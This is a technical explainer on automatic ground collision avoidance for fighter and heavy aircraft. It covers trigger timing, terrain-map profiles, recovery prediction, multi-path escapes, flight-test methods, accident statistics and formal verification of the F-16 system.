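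Shallow dives are also sensitive to small changes in angle. Gray gives the example of a dive at Mach 0.9 with 8 seconds of margin. If the planned angle is 70 degrees and the pilot flies it 10 degrees too steep, the margin falls to 6.6 seconds. If the planned angle is 5 degrees, the same error leaves 1.4 seconds.

The gap can also disappear if the system plans the wrong escape. Available reaction time is the time left before one particular manoeuvre stops working, but the pilot may have others. Suplisson gives the example of a transport or tanker approaching a mountain. Such an aircraft climbs poorly, so a system that could only pull up would have to start miles away, while the pilot could still comfortably turn and fly around. The intervention would be a nuisance even though the pull-up was about to stop working. This matters less on an F-16, because a fighter can usually climb over whatever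 is in front of it.

Suplisson concludes that heavy aircraft would need their own flight tests to find when their pilots would object to an intervention. The 1.5-second figure came from human pilots of one kind of fighter, and a software controller might have no comparable limit.

### Letting the pilot choose the clearance

In the 1990s, test pilots could set a minimum height, which also affected when the system acted. According to an early FlightGlobal report on the US-Swedish tests, warning symbols lit up for five seconds if the predicted path fell below that height, and the automatic recovery began if the danger remained.

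The system adds the chosen clearance to the height of the ground and calculates a recovery that must stay above the total. The altitude at which the system intervenes therefore still varies with the dive.

Pilots can match the clearance to the mission, but setting it too high can cause nuisance activations. Raising it from 50 feet to 500 makes the system act 1.1 seconds earlier in the 30-degree dive, which could use up nearly all of the gap. In a 5-degree dive, the system acts more than six seconds earlier. A pilot who sets 50 feet for a low-level run and forgets to raise it afterwards has less margin for error for the rest of the flight.

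### The F-22's line in the sky

The F-22 programme kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scanning with a floor at a preset altitude, which its engineers call the Line in the Sky. Test crews flew the first mission with it on 18 July 2013, according to the 412th Test Wing's *July 18, 2013*.

The Air Force Safety Center explains that the pilot of the stealth fighter in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as an artificial floor. On the F-16 and F-35, the software instead adjusts the recovery altitude throughout the flight to suit the terrain below.

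Two incidents over water suggest that the trigger height varies here, unlike the fixed height that did badly in the worked example. In December 2016, a disoriented F-22 pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute towards a floor of 1,000 feet. The alert sounded at 1,540 feet, the pilot pulled out, and the aircraft levelled off at 1,430. In March 2021, another F-22 was diving at about 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down. The software took over at 4,520 feet and the aircraft bottomed out at 1,730.

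The second aircraft lost nearly 2,800 feet in its recovery, so it would have hit the sea if the system had waited until 1,540 feet to act. The floor probably limits how low the recovery may go, and the software works out how early it must start, though the two pilots may instead have set different floors. If the floor works this way, the F-22 also uses something like available reaction time, measured to an imaginary flat surface instead of the real ground.

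A flat floor avoids the risk of errors in terrain data because the software uses none. Over the sea or a plain, it probably works nearly as well as a map. In mountains, a floor above the highest peak would keep the pilot out of the valleys, and a lower one wouldn't prevent collisions with peaks that rise above it. These drawbacks matter less for the F-22 than they would for an F-16, because the F-22's main job is to fight other aircraft, usually well above the ground.

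### Replacing the prediction with a formula

In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) tried to time the intervention with a control barrier function instead of a predicted recovery path. A control barrier function measures how far a system is from a limit and comes with a rule about how fast the system may approach it. The computer changes the pilot's commands only when they break the rule, and then only as much as needed to satisfy it.

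For ground collision the rule is

*a* + *k*₂*v* + *k*₁*h* ≥ 0,

where *h* is the height above a safety buffer over the terrain, *v* is the rate of climb (negative in a dive), *a* is the upward acceleration, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive constants. High above the ground the last term is large, so the pilot can do anything. As the aircraft gets lower, the rule demands more and more upward acceleration.

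In a steady dive *a* is zero, so the rule starts to restrict the pilot when *h* divided by the rate of descent falls to *k*₂/*k*₁. That quotient is a time to impact, measured to the top of the buffer. With fixed constants, the design would therefore have the weakness of any time-to-impact trigger. No single threshold suits both dives in the worked example, because the last safe moment comes 2.7 seconds before impact in one and 4.7 seconds in the other.

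Altunkaya and Özkol let the constants vary with the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed, which is the "adaptive" part. They optimised the constants in advance for a grid of flight conditions, looking for values that produced a late, hard and continuous pull-up ending just above the buffer. In flight, the computer would only need to look up the values. A second set of barrier functions keeps the aircraft from stalling or exceeding its g limit.

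A simulated F-16 flew 850 random dives over flat ground to test the design, with a 100 m buffer. The dives started between 1,000 and 5,000 m, at speeds up to 350 m/s and with the nose as much as 75 degrees down. The aircraft avoided the ground in 849 dives (99.88 percent), and on average its lowest point was right at the buffer.

The one failure was probably unavoidable. The aircraft started at 1,121 m, flying at 330 metres per second with its nose 65 degrees down and its wings banked past vertical. By the arithmetic of the worked example, rolling for one second and then pulling up, even at 9 g, would have used about 1,100 m of altitude. The failure is therefore little evidence against the design, and the success rate is only weak evidence for it, because that rate depends on how many hard cases the random draw included.

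The term "nuisance-free" in Altunkaya and Özkol's title needs similar caution. They count an intervention as nuisance-free if it uses the strongest command allowed and just clears the buffer. That is a reasonable stand-in for pilots' judgment, but no pilot flew the simulation or rated a recovery, as pilots did in 1997. When Altunkaya and Özkol simulated a pilot who kept pushing towards the ground, the system's pitch commands switched rapidly on and off, which a real pilot might well dislike.

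The system is also mostly untested over mountains. The 850 dives used no terrain, and two further scenarios used a smooth artificial landscape that the software scanned 750 m ahead, or three seconds of flight at 250 metres per second. After one second to start the recovery, a 5 g pull-up would lift a level aircraft only about 80 m before it reached the edge of the scan. Omitting the prediction saves computing time over flat ground, but over a ridge the system still needs data on the terrain ahead.

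Barrier functions have since flown on a fighter, in a form that uses prediction. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested their system on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, in 14 scenarios over five flights. Pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, which included altitude floors and ceilings, but the system kept the aircraft within all of them.

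In one design, a computer continually predicts a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and works out how close the aircraft is to the point where the manoeuvre would no longer work and the available reaction time is zero. As the aircraft approaches that point, the computer blends more and more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, rather than waiting until the last moment and taking over completely.

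Such a system intervenes earlier than Auto GCAS would, but more gently. The 1997 tests don't show whether pilots would consider that a nuisance, because every recovery they rated was a full roll and 5 g pull-up. Pilots might accept slight resistance at two seconds even though they would resent a complete takeover, but finding out would require new dives and ratings.

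## Computing and flying the recovery

A last-second takeover works only if the recovery is ready before anyone needs it. The F-16's software therefore predicts a new recovery twelve times a second throughout the flight, even when the aircraft is nowhere near the ground. Much simplified, the program that Suplisson and Skoog describe looks like this:

```
repeat 12 times a second:
    state = position, speed, attitude, weight, stores, thrust
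    if the integrity checks fail: stand by and skip the rest
    area = scan shape for the current flight path
    for each range bin in area:
        profile[bin] = highest terrain point in the bin + buffer
    path = delay, then roll and pull-up, then straight climb
    if path touches profile in any bin:
        roll to wings level and pull 5 g
            until the aircraft is clear or the pilot cancels
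        return control
```

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels about 21 metres between consecutive passes. In a 60-degree dive, it drops 18 metres in that time.

### Turning the map into a profile

The system relies on a stored map because a forward-looking radar could reveal the fighter to an enemy. The map's quality therefore limits how well the system can protect the aircraft.

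The US military's older terrain data was not good enough. Cartographers had assembled it over decades from surveys of very uneven quality. Suplisson cites NASA engineers who found height errors of hundreds of feet, in places over a thousand, and breaks where map squares met.

The F-16 instead uses terrain heights, spaced roughly 90 m apart, that the Space Shuttle Endeavour measured by radar in February 2000. They are much more consistent because a single mission collected them in about ten days. The radar often measured the tops of trees and buildings rather than the ground, which is useful because the aircraft has to avoid those too. The shuttle mapped only the land between 60 degrees north and 56 degrees south, so flights over central Alaska or most of Norway need data from another source.

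On each pass, the software selects an area of the map ahead of the aircraft. Skoog's briefing shows three shapes for this area, two kinds of fan and a circle. The software divides the area into bands by distance, called range bins, and keeps only the highest point in each. If a bin contains heights of 310, 340 and 420 m, the profile records 420 m. This reduces the three-dimensional terrain to a list of heights by distance, which a computer can quickly compare with a flight path.

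This shortcut discards the terrain's left-right position, so a peak at the edge of the fan counts as if it stood directly in the way. This is safe but pessimistic. In early flight tests, points on canyon walls raised the profile so much that pilots couldn't fly as low as they wanted between the walls. Engineers again put non-interference ahead of preventing collisions, adding a check that detects deliberate low flying and narrows the scan to the smallest usable shape. This reduced nuisance activations but also protection, since a hillside just outside the narrow strip no longer appears in the profile.

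### Predicting the recovery path

Skoog divides the predicted path into a delay, a manoeuvre and a straight climb.

The prediction assumes that the aircraft continues its current motion during the delay, so a jet in a tightening turn stays in the turn. In *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, a NASA patent on a later design, Skoog, Prosser and Hook (2017) include in the delay computing time, signal travel time and the time the aircraft takes to respond to its controls. Leaving out 0.2 seconds would put the whole predicted path 43 m too high in the 60-degree dive.

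The manoeuvre phase simulates the autopilot that will fly the recovery. A simple model that Suplisson uses for heavier aircraft shows the main physics. If *n* is the pull in g, μ the bank angle and γ the angle of the flight path above the horizontal, the path bends upwards at the rate

dγ/dt = (*g* / *V*)(*n* cos μ − cos γ).

In a shallow dive, cos γ is close to 1, so with the wings level the formula gives the 4 g used in the earlier examples. At 60 degrees of bank, a 5 g pull still bends the path upward, but with only 1.5 g. At 120 degrees, the aircraft is partly upside down, cos μ is negative, and pulling makes the dive steeper. The F-16's autopilot therefore starts rolling and pulling at the same time if the bank is 90 degrees or less. If the bank is greater, it rolls first and starts pulling as the bank passes through 90 degrees.

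After the pull-up, the prediction continues as a straight climb. This can reveal a second, higher ridge behind the first.

The prediction also needs the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust, because a fighter carrying bombs flies differently from an empty one. Suppose a lightly loaded F-16 at 150 metres per second is just fast enough for its wings to produce 5 g. With 30 percent more weight, the same lift gives only 3.8 g, and pulling out of a 30-degree dive takes about 108 m of height instead of 77 m. Thrust matters more in the climb, when the aircraft loses speed as it gains height. Wind can matter too, and Skoog and colleagues suggest estimating downdraughts from the horizontal wind and the shape of the land.

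### Turning errors into buffers

A navigation error in altitude shifts the whole predicted path, while a map error shifts the ground beneath it. If the autopilot pulls 4.5 g instead of 5, the aircraft loses about 30 m more height recovering from the 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second. The safety buffer for these errors can be added to the terrain or around the aircraft.

Skoog and colleagues describe how NASA's later design widens its terrain scan to allow for errors. The software combines the uncertainties in the aircraft's position and predicted track by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It then adds the wingspan and looks for high ground within the resulting radius. If the position is good to 30 m, the track is good to 1 degree and the wingspan is 10 m, the radius is about 45 m at 1 km ahead and 70 m at 3 km, because the effect of a small error in direction grows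 with distance.

This method gives a smaller total than simple addition, since independent errors rarely all reach their worst at once. For height errors of 20, 15 and 30 m, it gives a buffer of 39 m, compared with 65 m for addition. In the 30-degree dive, the smaller buffer makes the system act 0.3 seconds earlier than it would with perfect data, and the larger one 0.5 seconds earlier. In a 5-degree dive, the same buffers make it act 1.8 and 3 seconds earlier, and pilots start to see a recovery as a nuisance at 1.5 seconds. A more accurate map therefore lets the system wait longer, in addition to preventing missed mountains. But the smaller buffer is justified only if the errors are independent. If one fault can cause several of them at once, simple addition is safer.

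### What the pilot sees, hears and feels

An F-16 pilot who is awake should normally hear a spoken warning before the automatic recovery. It comes from a separate system, the Predictive Ground Collision Avoidance System, which assumes that the pilot will pull 4 g. A 4 g recovery needs more height than the automatic 5 g one, so it must start sooner, by about 0.6 seconds in the 30-degree dive. The pilot may get more time than that, depending on the clearance they have chosen. A flashing X appears on the displays inside the cockpit, and 1.1 seconds later another appears on the head-up display as a voice calls "pull up".

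If the pilot does nothing, the two chevrons close on the head-up display, a loud tone sounds, and Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright. It then pulls up at 5 g, which presses an 80 kg pilot into the seat as if they weighed 400 kg. The roll and pull-up last a little over four seconds in the 30-degree dive and nearly eight in the 60-degree one.

Saab's Gripen, a Swedish fighter, flies the same recovery but has the warnings built in. Arrows appear between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds before the computer acts, showing the pilot which way to roll and pull. Suplisson notes that the pilot is expected to fly the recovery, with the automatic system as a backup.

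A conscious pilot who has seen the chevrons and braced can pull harder than the system does. In the 30-degree dive, the pull-up uses about 213 m of height at the system's 5 g, 142 m at 7 g and 107 m at 9 g.

A pilot who has fainted may still be unable to fly when the system returns control. The upward path gives the pilot more time. The prediction also keeps running, so the system should be able to recover the aircraft again if it enters another dive.

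### Where a single escape runs out

A preset pull-up suits a fighter much better than a transport or tanker. Suppose a ridge 500 m high stands straight across the path of an aircraft in level flight. The table shows how far from the ridge the aircraft must start either a climb over it or a level turn to avoid it. The distances exclude the time needed to roll and build up g. The heavy aircraft has the limits that Suplisson used in one simulation: 210 knots, 2 g and a climb no steeper than 15.8 degrees.

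| | Fighter at 490 knots, pulling 5 g | Heavy aircraft at 210 knots, pulling 2 g |
|---|---|---|
| Climb over the ridge | 1,160 m (4.6 seconds) | 1,930 m (17.9 seconds) |
| Turn away from it | 1,300 m (5.2 seconds) | 690 m (6.4 seconds) |

The fighter does slightly better by climbing over the terrain than by turning away from it. The heavy aircraft has to start a climb 18 seconds before reaching the terrain, but its pilot could wait until 7 seconds before and still avoid it by turning.

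Buffers increase the difference. Suplisson's simulations kept the aircraft at least 350 feet from the terrain. If the ridge is treated as 350 feet taller, the heavy aircraft has to start climbing about 3.5 seconds earlier, but the fighter only 0.4 seconds earlier.

Canyons can cause the same problem for a fighter. Suppose the 500 m wall crosses its path at an angle of 30 degrees, as it might where a valley bends. A pilot turning at 5 g can follow the bend from about 350 m away, but a straight pull-up has to start from 1,160 m. The system would therefore take over more than three seconds before the pilot needed to turn. This is an extreme case, because most valley walls slope, which makes the pull-up easier. Even so, Saab was considering separate logic for very low flying in the Gripen, to improve protection without causing more nuisance activations.

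### More than one way out

One remedy is to predict several escape paths and act only when the last of them is about to fail. The Navy's terrain warning system for the F/A-18 did this with two paths. In one, the aircraft rolled its wings level and pulled 5 g. In the other, it pulled 5 g at its current angle of bank. The system warned the pilot only when both paths hit the terrain. It checked ten times a second, and one of the paths had to hit the terrain on at least four checks, probably so that a momentary error wouldn't trigger a warning.

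NASA tried automatic recoveries along three paths on a small drone called DROID, which could pull up straight ahead or turn to either side at 40 degrees. An Android phone ran the software and stored the map. To make the map fit, NASA's engineers replaced the grid of heights with tilted tiles, which shrank the world's terrain data from about 400 gigabytes to 170 megabytes. They placed each tile above all the original points it covered, so the compression can make a recovery too early but not too late.

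The drone flew 21 sorties and 208 test runs between January and May 2012. For the first 15 sorties, the phone stayed on the ground and controlled the drone by radio, and lost signals made many runs unusable. The phone flew on board for the last six. Air Cache (2012) quotes Skoog, who managed the project, as saying that the system then consistently started its recoveries close to the last possible moment, even when the drone lost radio contact with the ground.

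The flights produced 52 valid recoveries, of which 24 went left, 26 went right and two went straight ahead. NASA's *DROID* (2012) shows one of them, a hard climbing turn to the right in front of a rocky ridge. With all three paths available, the drone made no nuisance recoveries. When the team switched off the left and right turns, the drone made several, which Suplisson describes as highly disruptive.

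That is good evidence for the extra paths, because the same drone and software flew with and without them. It is weaker evidence of how late a turn can come without frightening a crew, since nobody was on board. NASA later included ground collision avoidance in its general-purpose EVAA software, which LeClair and colleagues flew with a commercial autopilot.

### The best possible escape

A better path may lie between a system's preset paths, however many it has. Suplisson looked for it with optimal control, a branch of mathematics that finds the control inputs that minimize a chosen quantity, considering every path the aircraft could physically fly.

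Suplisson wanted the recovery to be aggressive, with at least one control at its limit, and timely, with the path just reaching the edge of the buffer. The computer can find such a recovery in two ways. It can search for the hardest escape, which takes the aircraft as far as possible from the terrain, and start when even that path only just clears the buffer. Or it can search for the gentlest escape that stays outside the buffer, and start when even that one needs a control at its limit. In a two-dimensional test with one obstacle, the two methods started the recovery at the same point. This makes sense because only one escape is left at the last possible moment, so it is both the hardest and the gentlest.

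For three dimensions, Suplisson chose the gentlest escape because the computer could find it faster. With a limit of 60 degrees of bank and 2 g, and equal weight on both controls, the cost is

*J* = ∫ [(μ / 60°)² + (*n* − 1)²] d*t*,

added up until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the terrain. Straight and level flight costs nothing, and steep banks and hard pulls cost the most.

Suplisson used this as a benchmark for a system with five preset paths, which John Trombetta was developing for heavy aircraft at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The paths were a 2 g climb straight ahead, a climbing turn to each side at 30 degrees of bank, and a level turn to each side at 60 degrees. In a simulated flight towards a mountain, the preset system took over after 15.0 seconds and flew the climbing turn to the right, while the optimal system took over after 16.5 seconds. At 15.0 seconds,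 the best available escape had a cost of 1.83, compared with 6.54 for the preset system's turn. A pilot could still have escaped with much less effort, and might well have considered the intervention a nuisance.

When Suplisson replaced one of the five preset paths with the optimal one, the system waited half a second longer. But these results are from one approach to one mountain. The simulation also updated only every half second, so the 1.5-second advantage is approximate. Suplisson's aircraft model can change its bank and pull instantly, while a real transport takes time to roll, so some of the advantage might disappear in flight.

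The method was too slow to use on board. Each solution took between 0.15 and 1.1 seconds, and the F-16 needs a new prediction every 0.08 seconds. Faster computers will help, but testing would remain difficult. Engineers can fly one preset roll and pull-up hundreds of times and learn exactly how it behaves, whereas an optimiser can produce a different path every time, including one that nobody has flown before an emergency.

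### Flying five paths

*Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) describes flight tests of the preset paths. The test aircraft was a Learjet whose controls engineers can reprogram to imitate other aircraft, and it flew against simulated terrain. The simulated terrain made it safe to test how the software chose a path, but the tests could not show what would happen if the map were wrong.

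Trombetta tested versions with three and five paths. In both, the software waited until every path led into the terrain, then flew the one with the longest time to collision, with a safety margin so that it still worked. Trombetta compared the results with the optimal solution and concluded that three paths were enough if all of them included a climb. Level turns are less useful because they work only where the ground to the side is lower than the aircraft.

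The flights also exposed weaknesses. Trombetta recommended more precise control of the climb angle and paths that adapt to how the aircraft is flying when the escape begins. The software also needed to keep checking the terrain during the escape rather than relying on the prediction that triggered it.

The next project, Have MEDUSA, used the same kind of Learjet. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, kept five paths but replaced Trombetta's simple model of the aircraft with one that also simulated its rotation. The software updated the paths up to 12.5 times a second and added a 200-foot buffer to the terrain. The predictions reached 30 seconds ahead, and their errors exceeded the project's criterion. At the full update rate, the Learjet still cleared the terrain in every case tested. The system showed no tendency towards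 nuisance activations, and the return of control to the pilot went well.

These results are compatible, because an error in the predicted path 30 seconds ahead does little harm if the software replaces the prediction 375 times before the aircraft reaches that point. Errors matter much more once the escape begins, when the other paths are no longer available. The buffer then has to cover any prediction error, unless the software can correct the escape as Trombetta recommended. The design in Skoog and colleagues' patent keeps to the chosen manoeuvre until a straight-ahead recovery becomes possible again. This prevents the aircraft from switching back and forth between escapes near the ground, but it also keeps the aircraft on a bad escape if the software has chosen one.

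## Testing a system by diving at the ground

An automatic recovery depends on the accuracy of the predicted path that triggers it. Engineers can compare the prediction with a simulator, but the simulator may contain the same mistakes, so a pilot eventually has to test the system by diving at the ground and letting it recover the aircraft.

### Three rounds of flying

The AFTI/F-16's total of over 2,500 automatic recoveries includes work on avoiding other aircraft as well as the ground. In 1995 the system prevented the loss of the test aircraft. Skoog lists the event without describing the circumstances, so it is hard to know how demanding the rescue was, but presumably nobody had staged it, unlike the other recoveries in the total.

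In 1998 the team moved to an F-16D closer to the production aircraft and flew a more refined version of the system, according to *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt et al., 1998). Sweden shared the work, and *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield et al., 1998) names its defence procurement agency and the manufacturer Saab as partners. The Swedish air force routinely flew at 100 feet over mountains and hit the ground about twice as often as the US Air Force. The campaign aimed to show that the system could prevent the common kinds of accident and to find where it got in the pilot's way. It included 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres.

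ACAT/FRRP, the project that prepared the system for production, flew far more. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for it, and NASA led the test team and supplied the chief pilot. Its test flights ran from autumn 2009 to August 2010, according to NASA's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology* (2010). Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights, just over 141 hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, or about one every five minutes. Fabara later put the recoveries at more than 2,000. The lower figure is probably more reliable because it dates from the end of the tests.

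An Air Force squadron began testing the production version in the autumn of 2011. By then engineers had adjusted the trajectory predictions, the recoveries, the altitude buffers and the pilot's controls. Fabara calls the changes minor, but they mean the 1,600 recoveries tested a slightly different system from the one that entered service.

### Leaving time for the system to fail

A test pilot has to assume the system may do nothing. In service, Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has less than a second left to react, so a pilot who waited to see whether it worked would have almost no chance to pull out if it didn't. The testers therefore needed the system to act earlier without changing how it worked.

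In 1998 the testers raised the floor, so that the software pulled up to avoid an imaginary surface well above the real ground. In the test that simulated a pilot fainting, the floor was at 6,000 feet and the aircraft was descending at roughly 730 feet per second when the system took over. If the system had failed completely, the pilot would have had about eight seconds to start a recovery.

The table shows how much clearance gives each margin in the two dives from the earlier worked example, at 250 metres per second.

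| Available reaction time if the system fails | Clearance in the 30-degree dive | Clearance in the 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 500 m | 870 m |
| 3 seconds | 375 m | 650 m |
| 2 seconds | 250 m | 430 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 190 m | 325 m |

Skoog's 2009 briefing sets out the method for ACAT/FRRP, which worked down through these margins:

1. **Simulate every run.** A detailed simulation predicted the available reaction time before anyone flew the dive.
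2. **Start with at least four seconds.** The first flights checked the simulation and PARS, the recovery that the pilot can trigger, and collected data where the simulation was poor.
3. **Build down.** For runs that re-created accidents, the crew reduced the margin to 3, then 2, then 1.5 seconds, and no further.
4. **Set up the dive with the control room.** The crew confirmed the settings by radio, flew to a starting point and aimed at the target, such as a desert summit called Warlock Peak. They checked that Auto GCAS was active and reported that they were on conditions, and the control room counted down.
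5. **Abort if anything drifts.** Engineers on the ground watched altitude, dive angle, bank, airspeed and the state of the system, while the crew watched the ground. On an abort call the pilot squeezed the gun trigger to start PARS, then recovered manually.
6. **Rate the recovery.** The crew did this after the aircraft had cleared the peak.
7. **Stop at the crew's comfort limit.** If the crew didn't want to go lower, the sequence ended there, even with more than 1.5 seconds in hand.

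The control room was a modified trailer with eight workstations and its own generator. It needed live data because a small error in the dive can use up the margin. In one 1998 run, the pilot was re-enacting the accident in which a pilot watches his bomb fall and lets the nose drop. The plan allowed for about 20 degrees nose-down, but the aircraft reached 28 and the control room staff called an abort. By the arithmetic of the worked example, recovering at 400 knots takes about 135 m of height from a 20-degree dive and about 220 m from a 28-degree dive.

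The pilot recovered about a second before the system would have acted, and other air traffic prevented a second attempt. Aborts like this keep crews alive, but they also exclude the dives that went off plan, and real accidents probably resemble those dives more than the ones flown as planned. For a run imitating an unconscious pilot in a steep dive, the test pilot had tight tolerances of 10 degrees of dive, 20 degrees of bank and 50 knots.

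PARS was a good backup if the system failed to trigger, but it offered little protection against a faulty autopilot because it uses the same autopilot to fly the recovery. That is a reason to start with four seconds and to have the pilot finish an aborted run by hand.

### What the dives measured

The 2009 plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, and different terrain and external loads. But it kept a margin of at least 1.5 seconds in the accident re-enactments, so they did not test the smaller margin the system uses in service. This hardly affects what the tests show about the recovery, since an aircraft pulls up in much the same way a few hundred metres higher. It is a greater limitation for errors in the stored terrain, because the raised floor keeps them from doing harm in the tests.

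The 1998 pilots went closer, but according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, none of them would set the floor below 100 feet in a 30-degree dive at a mountainside. At 400 knots in that dive, 100 feet leaves about 0.3 seconds to react over level ground, and less over a rising slope. If some of them flew it at 100 feet, as the account implies, they tested the system within its service margin.

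How comfortable a run felt depended partly on the person. After a run straight at the same mountain, test pilot Kevin Prosser said he might not have waited two seconds longer, while the journalist in the back seat already wanted to pull up. The team had to allow for such differences between pilots when it processed the data.

In the simulated faint, the aircraft bottomed out 280 feet above its floor, so the system could have waited about 0.4 seconds longer. Prosser described the aircraft as "milliseconds away" from the imaginary ground, which makes the margin sound smaller than it was.

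Flying also exposed hazards that a simulation of the aircraft would miss. In one demonstration, the recovery began with a sharp push to negative 1 g. A spare data cartridge, heavier than a videotape, broke through the cover of a map case, hit the canopy and flew towards the back seat. The pull-up then slammed it onto a panel between the cockpits. The recovery had worked correctly, but the cartridge could have injured someone.

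### Testing that nothing happens

The system must act in time during a protection run and must not act at all during a nuisance run, in which the pilot flies low and hard. Skoog's plan included separate blocks of flights to test nuisance potential, in three stages labelled structured, non-structured and operational assessment. The names suggest a progression from set manoeuvres to free flying and then to something like a real mission.

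The separation is important because making the system act earlier would improve the protection results but worsen the nuisance results. The team already had the pilots' 1.5-second limit as a criterion for dives, but they had to test low flying by flying low.

In the 1998 demonstration, Prosser set the floor at 50 feet and flew a tactical course at about 200 feet and 520 to 560 knots. He crossed power lines, flew through cuts in the hills and rolled upside down to pull over ridges, and the system never triggered an automatic recovery. With the floor raised to 200 feet, he then deliberately grazed it while crossing a peak. The system responded with a brief, mild pull-up that the team compared to a speed bump.

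The last ACAT/FRRP flight covered Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, and combined low flying with re-enacted accidents. Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer on board, saw the aircraft fly low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation. Canney had worked on the design since 1989 and was not neutral, but he was reporting whether a 5 g pull-up had occurred, which is a matter of fact.

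These results are persuasive for the flying they covered, but that flying was done by test pilots who knew the system well, mostly over the deserts and mountains around one base. The protection runs usually had a much higher floor than the nuisance runs, so the claim that one setting can both prevent collisions and avoid nuisance activations depends partly on the simulation. The runs at the mountainside are the best direct evidence for that claim, because their 100-foot floor is close to the 50 feet that Prosser used for low flying.

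### The 98 percent

In 2009 Skoog, citing a 1998 evaluation, said the system would have prevented 98 percent of the F-16's past accidents. The percentage must refer to ground collisions, since an automatic pull-up can't prevent accidents caused by engine failure. Skoog's team had studied the aircraft's accident history with the Air Force Safety Center to find out which kinds of accidents the system might prevent.

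This figure is a judgment about old accidents, not a success rate from the test flights. FlightGlobal reported a similar estimate as testing got under way, saying the system could eliminate 95 percent of military accidents of this type. Griffin and colleagues later claimed that it would have prevented every past F-16 case, but only those with the landing gear up. The three figures may differ mainly because they count different accidents.

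Such a percentage is based on few accidents. Fabara reports 34 US Air Force F-16 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004. In a set of that size, changing the verdict on one accident changes the result by about three percentage points, so the difference between 95 and 98 percent means very little.

A bigger problem is that the team based its test programme on the same accident history. Engineers who know how past pilots died will build a system that handles those cases, but future accidents may differ. A reviewer also has to assume that the system would have been switched on, with good data and not in standby. If it would have been available in only 95 percent of those accidents, the 98 percent falls to 93.

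Accident records contain only flights that ended in accidents. They can show how many crashes a recovery might have prevented, but not how many safe flights a faulty recovery would have turned into crashes, how often pilots would have switched the system off, or whether they would have taken more risks with it on board. The 98 percent is best read as the share of past accidents that the design could have addressed. That is still useful, because it means nearly all the aircraft could have avoided the ground if something had flown a recovery in time.

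### How far flight hours go

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per trial, with 95 percent confidence. This is because a system that fails each trial with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n*, and that chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

If all 1,600 ACAT/FRRP recoveries worked, the failure rate is probably below about one in 530, which is excellent for a system that acts when the pilot would otherwise die. But this calculation assumes that the trials were a random sample of real emergencies, whereas engineers had chosen and simulated these runs and kept them within limits.

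The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for harm caused by the system. Flying 141 hours without a dangerous fault would rule out only fault rates higher than about one every 47 hours. In the earlier example, a fleet lost one aircraft to the ground every 200,000 hours. To show by flight testing alone that the system caused fewer crashes than that, it would have to fly about 600,000 hours without a dangerous fault.

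Flight testing therefore provides the least support for the highest-ranked requirement, "do no harm". Confidence in it has to come mainly from the design: the integrity monitors, the redundant flight control computer and analysis of what happens when each part fails. Engineers can also inject faults, which produces evidence much faster than waiting for them to occur.

Hobbs and colleagues define verification as checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation as checking that it meets the needs of its users. The protection runs were mostly verification, and the nuisance flights provided much of the validation. Together they contribute to what Hobbs and colleagues call assurance, which is justified confidence based on evidence. They aren't a proof, which would have to cover every dive in a given range, including those nobody flew.

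In *Phd Defense by Kerianne Hobbs*, the summary of her doctoral dissertation, Hobbs (2020) explains why engineers want more than tests. She argues that tests and simulations sample only part of a system's possible states, and that engineers can't safely fill in the gaps when the system is large and nonlinear.

### What anyone has proved

Formal verification shows mathematically that a model meets a requirement from every allowed starting state. The first step is to write the requirement precisely enough for a computer to analyse. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) reports that researchers applied formal sentence patterns to 90 percent of the Auto GCAS requirements. A pattern might read "while the landing gear is down, the system shall always be in standby". Writing requirements this way can expose gaps and contradictions, but it doesn't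 show that the software meets them.

Hobbs's dissertation drew on the F-16 system for requirements that other collision avoidance systems might share. It then formally specified requirements for a conceptual spacecraft manoeuvring close to another object. It analysed the spacecraft's requirements, not the F-16's, using model checking, in which a program searches a model's possible behaviours for violations.

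The formal work closest to the F-16 is a public test problem from *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018). It simulates an F-16 using 16 variables: twelve for the aircraft's motion, one for the engine's lag and three for the controller's internal state. After a short delay, the simulated aircraft flies a simplified version of the F-16's recovery, and the main question is whether it always stays above the ground.

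The paper proposes 26 versions of the problem, some with a shifted centre of gravity or aerodynamic forces that differ from the standard values by up to 55 percent. It offers no proof for any of them. The mathematics is awkward because the forces come from wind tunnel tables, which put kinks in the equations where one table entry gives way to the next. The problem is still much simpler than the real one because it assumes flat ground and has no terrain map or models of the sensors or actuators. According to a footnote, the code and recovery logic are "in no way connected" to those of the real system.

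The later competition results are mostly about finding crashes. Programs called falsification tools run repeated simulations, using each result to steer the next towards a violation. In *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019) gave each tool 50 attempts at the F-16 problem, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. The aircraft started banked at 36 to 51 degrees, with its nose pointing between straight down and 7 degrees past vertical.

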